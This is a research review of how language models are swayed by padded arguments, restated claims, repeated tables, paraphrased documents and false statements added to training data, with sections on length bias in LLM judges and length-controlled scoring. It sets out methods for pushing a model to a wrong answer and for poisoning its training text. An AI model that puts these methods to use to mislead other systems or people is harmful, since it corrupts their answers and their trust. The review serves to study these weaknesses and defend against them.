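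Next, they fixed the total length at 362 tokens, the average length of the original working, and repeated the conclusion between one and ten times at the beginning, middle or end. Padding filled the remaining space. The persuasion rate was between 72.4% and 74.9% across all 30 combinations, and 73% to 74% when the conclusion appeared only once.

Zhao and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim about repetition than their conclusion that length and repetition both cause persuasion. Adding one restatement of the conclusion to the finished argument raised the rate by about 11 points over padding of similar length. Replacing padding with nine further copies added nothing. Repeating a sentence ten times made the message more persuasive overall, but only because it made the message longer. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models largely discount an exact repeat, though repetition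 across separate documents may work differently.

### What the experiment leaves open

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect of padding to length bias, but the padding might instead make it harder for the receiver to draw on its knowledge, leaving the persuader's "D" as the easiest answer to give. Several hundred meaningless symbols are unlike ordinary text, and they push the question further from the point where the receiver has to answer. The experiment shows that length changed the answers, but not why. A useful control would add the same filler to a prompt in which nobody argues for D, and count how often the receiver still switches away from the right answer.

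The researchers also examined the receiver's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the persuader's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer on average, and each token of the explanation received 0.03%. When the researchers hid the conclusion from the model, it was no longer persuaded. This result is weak evidence that the model ignored the explanation, because hiding the conclusion may also have hidden which option the persuader was arguing for. Zhao and colleagues accept this point, and note that attention weights don't prove what caused an answer.

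The options also stayed in fixed positions, which is a weakness because a model may favour one letter over another. In a check with D as the right answer and A as the target, the differences between models persisted but the persuasion rates changed. Most of the tests also used a single message instead of a conversation.

The filler results come from one pair of small models. The benefit of visible working has better support. Zhao and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another, running some both with and without reasoning. When reasoning models showed their working, persuasion rates on MMLU rose by 21 points on average. But all seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may be harder to persuade with padding.

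### Reasoning and warnings as defences

If a receiver switches because it answers too quickly, letting it reason first should help. Turning on a receiver's reasoning mode lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also helped slightly, but neither method removed the effect.

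A receiver's own reasoning can also lead it to the persuader's answer. One question was which animals were the source of the influenza viruses that caused most pandemics. The persuader argued for "humans" because a virus must adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. The receiver went through this argument at length, gradually replaced the question about origins with one about adaptation, and chose "humans".

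Zhao and colleagues also wrote a prompt to help receivers detect empty or misleading rhetoric. It told the receiver to identify statements in the message that were misleading, incorrect or irrelevant, explain why they should not affect its answer, and then decide from the question and its own knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as the persuader, the prompt clearly reduced persuasion in several receivers, including ones that had been easy to persuade.

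Part of that improvement may come from the extra reasoning, since the original prompt allowed only a single letter and the new one asked for an evaluation first. The test would also have given a perfect score to a receiver that ignored every message, because the receiver always started with the right answer and the persuader always argued for a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can suppress useful updating, but they don't measure how much. Measuring this would require trials in which the receiver starts with a wrong answer and the persuader argues for the right one.

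### Length bias in models that score answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. They use these judgments to compare models and sometimes to train them, so a judge that rewards length can lead to models that write too much. The judge is comparing answers rather than revising its own answer to a factual question, and there may be no single right answer. This makes a bias toward length harder to identify, because the longer answer may be better.

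In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer when the difference in length was large. To test whether this was a bias, they compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with those people had already made between pairs of conversations. Both models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but agreed much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. On a measure where 0 means equal agreement in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

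People in that dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, and Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from human ratings and applied it too widely. They also describe a cruder test by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

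Later judges differ more from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

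Soumik also tried several remedies. One was to ask the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict. Another was to combine this reasoning with a scoring rubric, show the judge each pair in both orders, and record a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With the combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
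| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favored padded answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference. But Claude's score is a net difference of only six pairs, and its preference for short answers disappeared under both remedies. GPT-4o moved from near neutral to a clear preference for longer answers. None of the remedies Soumik tried reliably reduced length bias across the judges. The rubric may have encouraged this bias, since two of its five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer can seem to have more of both.

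In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the answer meant to expand on the original was actually shorter. Soumik went by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer answer, even though the other answer had the added elaboration.

A second set of 25 pairs tested whether the judges recognized useful length. Each pair contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 182 words. With the plain prompt, the judges chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer text would have scored 100%, so the result is weak evidence that Llama or the Gemini models recognized useful length. It is more informative for Claude and GPT-4o, because it shows that they didn't simply prefer short answers.

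### Correcting scores for length

If researchers can't make a judge neutral, they can try to remove the effect of length from its scores afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method, developed for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

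The original win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against its own standard answers by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from three things: the model, the length of its answer, and the instruction. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the formula is:

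log odds of a win = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline. In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference between the two models. The function tanh levels off at 1, so lengthening an already very long answer has little further effect. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the two ψ values measure how strongly each model's results depend on it.

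To obtain the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline on every instruction, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 1. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76. The logistic function converts these log odds into a win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the log odds are 0 and the win rate is 50%.

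The correction greatly reduced the benefit of asking for more detail. The baseline's controlled win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction also changed the ranking of models. One version of GPT-4 that wrote fairly short answers gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

A developer could still exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then penalized large values of φ, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%.

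Another problem arises when a model almost never writes an answer as short as the baseline's. The regression then extrapolates the judge's preferences to answers the model didn't give. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a reliable estimate requires some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. It suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when the range is too narrow.

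### When longer answers are better

The deeper objection to length control is that a longer answer may cover more of the question, and a judge should then prefer it. The regression can't separate a preference for coverage from a preference for padding. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more, φ will include some of that advantage, and setting the length term to zero will remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes we want to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

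In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal research, answer length and accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.7 across models, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by length and by accuracy gave the same order. The paper's interpretation is that more capable models tend to write more, not that writing more makes them accurate. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, among the shortest in the test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged only 536 words, so a good answer did not have to be long.

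Dubois and colleagues support their correction mainly by comparing AlpacaEval's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had been giving length more weight than people do. However, the improvement was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The voters may also have a length bias of their own, so a judge could agree with them without weighing content correctly.

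### Length bias in tests from 2026

Recent results still depend heavily on how researchers measure length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and found almost no length bias in any of them. The largest bias score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The study used one rubric and one measure of length, and it warns against generalizing to other tasks.

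*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini, as one of four judges comparing summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, although winners and losers differed in length by only 13 or 14 words on average. Longer summaries had an advantage with every judge.

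Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. A word counter checked each draft, and the model received only the count, the target and the difference. The average length gap between winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. This made the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much of the original advantage was bias. A few extra words can add another fact from the article, and rewriting a summary to a set length also changes its content.

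Cases where the worse answer is the longer one test a judge more directly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers written in different styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate. The paper compared it with 14 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Jev 1.14 lost the least of these, at 12.9 points, and the others lost between 15.0 and 33.1. An elaborate answer may differ from a plain one in style as well as length, so these losses aren't purely due to length.

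*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested padding on newer models and found the opposite bias. The judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge compared two answers to a mathematics or science question. Both reached the right result, but one was clearer and more coherent. Earlier tests of this kind padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would look unbiased or even more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer in a separate test.

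GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, as in the early studies, but the five judges from 2026 were biased against them. A judge counted as biased if it changed at least 5 in 100 verdicts for the wrong reason, beyond the changes that occurred when it was given the same prompt twice. All five 2026 judges met that threshold when the better answer was padded, even though they were told to ignore length. Only three of the eight decision models in the study met it.

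Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judge is supposed to reward. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, but it does make it less clear, and one answer was originally better because it was clearer. A reader who wanted a clear explanation might reasonably prefer the unpadded answer too. The judges were also comparing two correct answers. A model that marks padding down in that setting might still give up its own right answer after reading a padded argument for a wrong one, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

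## Does repeating a claim make a model accept it?

Repeating a claim often makes a language model more likely to accept it, even when every copy comes from the same source. In one experiment, 13 models preferred a social media user's table to a government record once the table appeared twice. But other models discount repeats, and the evidence that paraphrases of one document persuade better than several different documents is weaker than it looks.

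### The illusory truth effect in models

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues looked for it in 1,000 people recruited online and in text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 of them for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The researchers simulated 1,000 participants by running the model with different selections of statements. The model had no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed its ratings from the first.

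Both the model and people rated a statement as more true if they had earlier rated it on something other than truth. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the rise was 0.54 points in the model and 0.26 in people. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not rise. The effect also disappeared in both the model and people when their first rating was of the statement's truth. However, the model was a poor judge of truth. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average rating of 6 (definitely true), while people gave it 2.

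The effect depended on the model. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the 100 statements with four newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed and the other 15 appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three unseen ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored on average.

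| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Repetition had no measurable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and very little on Llama's, but it raised Gemma's and Qwen's by about a point. Bouleimen and colleagues classify only Gemma's response as a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Even that case isn't clear-cut, since Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point. They attribute Qwen's response to mere exposure, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind. Whatever the cause, both models rated a claim as truer after reading it five times without any evidence.

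All four models are small. They were also told to act as social media users, so they may have been imitating human credulity, and their ratings may not match what they would say as assistants. Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves.

### A repeated table against a more credible source

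In these rating tests, nothing in the prompt contradicted the repeated statement. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether repetition could overcome a good reason to believe the other side. It used 373 fictional entities, including people, buildings and organisations, so models couldn't rely on anything learned in training. For each entity, the researchers took a table of its attributes and made alternative versions with a single value changed, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner, and agree on her height, education and nationality, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

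The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government office, newspaper, named person or social media user. The receiving model read both tables and chose between the two values by answering with a letter. Schuster and colleagues recorded the token probability of each letter and showed every pair in both orders, because many models favoured one position. They measured source preference by how much the probability of an answer changed when they added source names to otherwise identical tables.

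The study tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven preferred claims from government offices and newspapers to claims from named people and social media users. That preference is reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else, since a civil registry is more likely to have the right date of birth than an anonymous account.

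To test repetition, the researchers set a government table against a conflicting social media table and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The results table shows the average change in source preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one table and one source on each side.

| Social media side | Copies of the table | Users named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's table, repeated | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
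| Two users, each with the same table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |

A second copy from the same user adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1), so the change in the first row should be zero. Instead, it was large enough to make all 13 models favour the social media user's value over the government's. A second user may provide real corroboration, but that corroboration is equally strong whether the table appears once or twice, so a rational reader would respond equally in the last two rows. The models responded more than five times as strongly when the table appeared twice, and mostly kept their preference for the government when it appeared once. When the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to two users instead of one added only about 4 points.

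Most models also preferred a repeated table marked "No source available" to a single table with a named source. The effect of repetition was even larger when neither table had a source, which suggests that source names had reduced it somewhat.

This design makes repetition unusually likely to matter. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) points out that the repeated table always acts as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims, and that the repeats are all exact copies. The receivers had no prior knowledge about Sarah Kim and had to answer without reasoning first. Further exact repeats had little effect of their own in the tests by Kawada and Kellis and by Zhao and colleagues, where models did have relevant knowledge. The 30-point effect may therefore not carry over to questions a model can answer from its own knowledge.

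Newer models also differ from one another. *GraphEcho* (2026) tested agents that gather evidence from a graph in which several paths can lead back to the same origin. Qwen3-4B responded more to redundant paths than to additional origins. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini instead lowered their probability for a claim when redundant paths supported it and raised it when new origins did. But when other evidence contradicted the claim, redundant support raised both models' probability for it without changing how often they judged that the evidence supported it.

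### Training a model to ignore repeats

The simplest remedy is to warn the model about repetition. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, then added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect in all four model families, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition.

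Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the original model would answer the same prompt without the repeat. Their loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

loss = λ × KL(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + (1 − λ) × KL(T(U) ‖ S(R))

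T and S are the answer probabilities of the original model (the teacher) and its copy (the student). U is a prompt with one table on each side, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher when nothing is repeated. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

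Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to the government's value and 0.4 to the social media user's. After the user's table is repeated, the student assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence in the second term is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Training reduces it by moving the student back towards 0.6 and 0.4. The method therefore preserves the model's existing preferences without teaching it which sources to trust.

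The training examples used newspapers and named people, and the test used government offices and social media users. When a government source conflicted with a table with no source, the effect of repetition on Gemma's preference fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%, after fine-tuning and with a prompt to consider credibility. The model's preference for the government source without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When a social media user conflicted with the government, the effect of repetition fell by a similar proportion, from 33.2 points to 7.2. These results come from one small model, and both the fine-tuning and the prompt contributed to them.

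The remedy could also teach a model to ignore real corroboration. After training, the model responded more similarly to one table naming two users and to two identical tables from two users, as it should. But Schuster and colleagues didn't test agreeing reports that people had written independently, and a model that had learned to disregard every additional table on the same side would also do well on their test.

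They also note that software could just delete the duplicates in a setting as simple as theirs. Deleting them is much harder when the copies are reworded.

### Paraphrases of one document and several distinct documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested reworded copies using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 paragraphs from web pages that argue for one answer or the other. Naphade recorded each model's answer without any documents, then gave the model up to ten documents that all opposed that answer. In one version these were different web paragraphs, and in the other they were a language model's paraphrases of a single document.

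| Model | Flip rate, distinct documents | Flip rate, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Naphade concludes that redundancy changes models' answers more than diversity does, and that models mistake repetition for consensus. With 200 questions, a gap of 6 or 7 points in one model could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to fully explain a gap that appears in all four. It is harder to show that repetition caused the gap.

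When models changed their answers, they did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the averages include only the answers that changed, and paraphrases may have eventually changed some of the more resistant ones. But Llama-3.1-70B also changed more answers after one or two distinct documents than after one or two paraphrases. Paraphrases changed more answers only as the number of documents grew. Nothing has been repeated after a single document, so any difference at that point must come from the texts themselves.

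A language model wrote the paraphrases, whereas the distinct documents were raw web text, some of which made almost no argument. One document, used as evidence that diamond mining doesn't help local economies, is only a reference to a journal article. Schuster and colleagues cite a finding by Tan and colleagues (2024) that models prefer machine-generated information, which would favour the paraphrases. Using the same model to rewrite the distinct documents would have removed this difference.

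The paraphrase version may also have used more documents. GroupQA has an average of four or five paragraphs on each side of a question, so most questions can't provide ten distinct documents against a model's answer. But a language model can write as many paraphrases as needed. Unless both versions stopped at the same number of documents for each question, some of the extra flips may have come from the extra documents.

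We can't learn much about argument strength from this experiment. Two models had labelled every document strong, medium or weak according to features such as citations and expert testimony, but Naphade considered the labels too subjective and didn't use them. About three-quarters of the documents were labelled weak, so a model may have seen paraphrases of one fairly clear document alongside several poor ones. A rational reader might also find the clear document more convincing. Because the questions are contested, we also can't tell which flips were mistakes.

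The effect weakened when Naphade started each model with one document on each side instead of none, and models changed their answers less often. In Llama-3.1-70B, additional paraphrases lost their influence sooner than distinct documents did, although paraphrases still had the advantage in some tests of smaller models. A system that searches the web usually finds more than one side of a contested question, so these mixed conditions are closer to ordinary use.

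Naphade also reports that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average, and treats this as evidence that reasoning doesn't correct the bias. But the models reasoned only after giving an initial answer, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they examined the documents for overlap before answering.

### Rewording a claim or adding detail

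An earlier experiment gives better evidence about rewording, because it compares short texts with the same number of sentences. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first asked six models factual questions. They then presented a sentence supporting a different answer and let each model choose its original answer, the new one or "uncertain". In one example, a model had answered that a season of a television series had 23 episodes, and the sentence gave the number as 15.

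The researchers extended the evidence to three sentences by repeating the original sentence, adding two rewordings of the claim, or writing a more detailed account, with information such as the title and date of the first episode. The table shows how often four of the models adopted the new answer on Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. The other two, both Llama 2 models, already adopted it more than 92% of the time after one sentence.

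| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Three wordings | Three detailed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 75% | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 81% | 87% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56% | 88% | 93% | 71% |

The last column uses a slightly smaller set of questions, on which a single sentence was up to 4 points more effective than on the full set. Even so, three wordings of one claim were far more persuasive than a detailed account for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and slightly more persuasive for the other two models. A rational reader would find the detailed account more persuasive, if there were any difference at all, because it gives them new details to check and a rewording doesn't.

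For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, plain repetition accounted for most of the increase in acceptance. Claude almost never kept its own answer even after one sentence, so repetition mainly reduced how often it chose "uncertain", from 42% of the time after one sentence to 12% after three copies. Exact copies did not raise ChatGPT's acceptance rate, but rewordings raised it by 12 points. A filter that removes only exact duplicates would have done little to protect ChatGPT.

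How often a text states the answer may explain much of this pattern. When Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced one of the three detailed sentences with the plain claim, GPT-4's rate rose from 59% to 70% and Claude's from 71% to 84%. The paper treats such increases as an improvement, since developers usually want a model to use the documents a search returns. The same method would work equally well for someone who wanted the model to accept a false answer.

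### Repetition in training data

Models also encounter repeated claims during training, where the text changes the model itself instead of only appearing in a prompt. Griffin and colleagues considered testing repetition this way, but decided it was more like learning facts at school than hearing a claim again. Training rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true, so a model that learns to reproduce a repeated falsehood is doing what it was trained to do. The Bayesian benchmark for a reader of arguments therefore doesn't apply directly.

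Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had a plausible false counterpart, such as that the rubber object used in hockey is called a "ball" rather than a "puck". The statements imitated encyclopedias, news reports, academic writing, forums and social media posts. They varied the proportion of statements that were false.

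When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the range was 27% to 33%. At 90% and 100%, the rate was above 55% for every model and peaked at about 64% in the largest. The paper's abstract puts the rate above 55% when only half the statements were false, but its detailed results contradict this. Mostly between 25% and 35% of answers matched neither version, whatever the share of false statements, so the models mainly switched from correct answers to false ones instead of becoming undecided. Individual answers tended to change abruptly after long periods of stability.

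Because every increase in false statements meant a decrease in true ones, the experiment measures the effect of their relative frequency, not of the number of repetitions. When the two were equally common, the models still gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because their original training had favoured the true one. The experiment's training was also unusually narrow. After more than 1,000 steps, some models could no longer justify their false answers coherently when asked, and produced loops or fragments instead.

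Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on varying numbers of false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared each model with a copy trained on the same number of true ones. After 500 false statements per fact, two small Qwen2.5 models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, all eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests on average.

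Repetition taught the models to complete the sentence much more reliably than to apply the claim. In a guessing game, the model answered seven questions, each about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city, out of eight, that best fitted the answers. Compared with truthful training, training on the false claim raised the share of games that ended in the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule was designed to tolerate a wrong answer, which reduced the effect, but the models also applied the claim unreliably in their individual answers. On a question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

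The false training still made all eight models pick the right city less often, and Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%. Some of its answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and together they could point to a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a smaller dose of real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of its new training text. In 15 of 36 answers to prompts asking it to describe or discuss the fires, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen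 of the 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson.

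## Do models treat copies as independent sources?

Some language models accept a claim far more readily after reading three reprints of one news story than after reading the story once, even when the prompt includes a note that all three share a source. Other models discount exact repeats. In an October 2026 test, two recent models gave partly dependent reports almost exactly the weight they deserved, but the prompt included an explanation of how the sources produced their reports. Most documents come with no such explanation, and a reader often can't infer one from the text.

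### Why the text alone often can't settle the question

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has examined the firm's audited accounts, the second has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other version, all three have read the same credit-rating report and built different arguments on it. The predictions justify much more confidence in a default in the first version, but a reader who sees only the predictions can't tell which version is true.

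Wording is an unreliable guide to whether reports are independent. Two reporters who separately check a birth register may write the same sentence, and a language model can turn one story into many that look unrelated. Bara shows that no method can always distinguish copying from independent agreement using only the reports, because the same reports can arise either way and call for different conclusions. For example, suppose a reader starts at a probability of 0.5 and sees two identical reports, each right 65% of the time. The reader should move to 0.65 if one report is a copy, and to 0.78 if they are independent. A reader who doesn't know which is true should end somewhere in between, depending on how common copying is.

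Bara gives an exact definition of a report that adds nothing:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the unknown truth, R is the set of reports the reader already has, and Z is the new report. I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that, for a reader who already has R, learning Z doesn't change the probability of any answer. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack, in which one person joins a computer network under many identities.

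The definition doesn't depend on wording, authorship or style of argument, so a long, original essay can add nothing and a repeated sentence can add a lot. Redundancy depends on what the reader already has. For example, a summary of a trial is redundant to someone who has read the trial but not to someone who hasn't. Two reports on the same long document aren't necessarily redundant, because the people writing them may pick out different facts. In Bara's model, further readings of one document add information up to a limit. The limit is lower when the readers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model may.

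Bara measured the effect of double counting by making more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that wrote and extracted reports from invented documents. Statistical formulas then pooled the reports into an estimate with a range of uncertainty. When the formula treated all the reports as independent, coverage (the share of cases in which the range contains the true value) fell from 0.940 with one report on a single piece of evidence to 0.263 with 32. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a 95% range is right for one report, treating 32 exact copies as independent narrows it by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. With normally distributed errors, the narrower range contains the true value only 27% of the time.

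These figures measure the pooling rule rather than a model's belief, because no model read the 32 reports and gave a judgment. They apply to systems that send one source to many agents and then combine the answers by formula. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate pieces of evidence to 16.

Bara also tested software meant to find the origins of reports by grouping similar ones, so that each group counts once. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of true origins changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the software was responding to the style of the reports.

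### Reprints of a news story

Copying is common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, and their software matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy in another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many matching articles were missing. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. News agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between papers with the same owner for 40, and licensed content for 22. Another 27 were false matches from shared boilerplate such as login pages.

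They then tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. The claims were about invented people (for example, that Ta Tasken was born in Lima), so the models had no knowledge to check them against. Each prompt contained one or more one-sentence reports attributed to invented newspapers, and the model answered whether the claim was true. The four models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Microsoft's phi4 (14 billion), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None was a leading model when the tests ran in late 2026. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

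| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |
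| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

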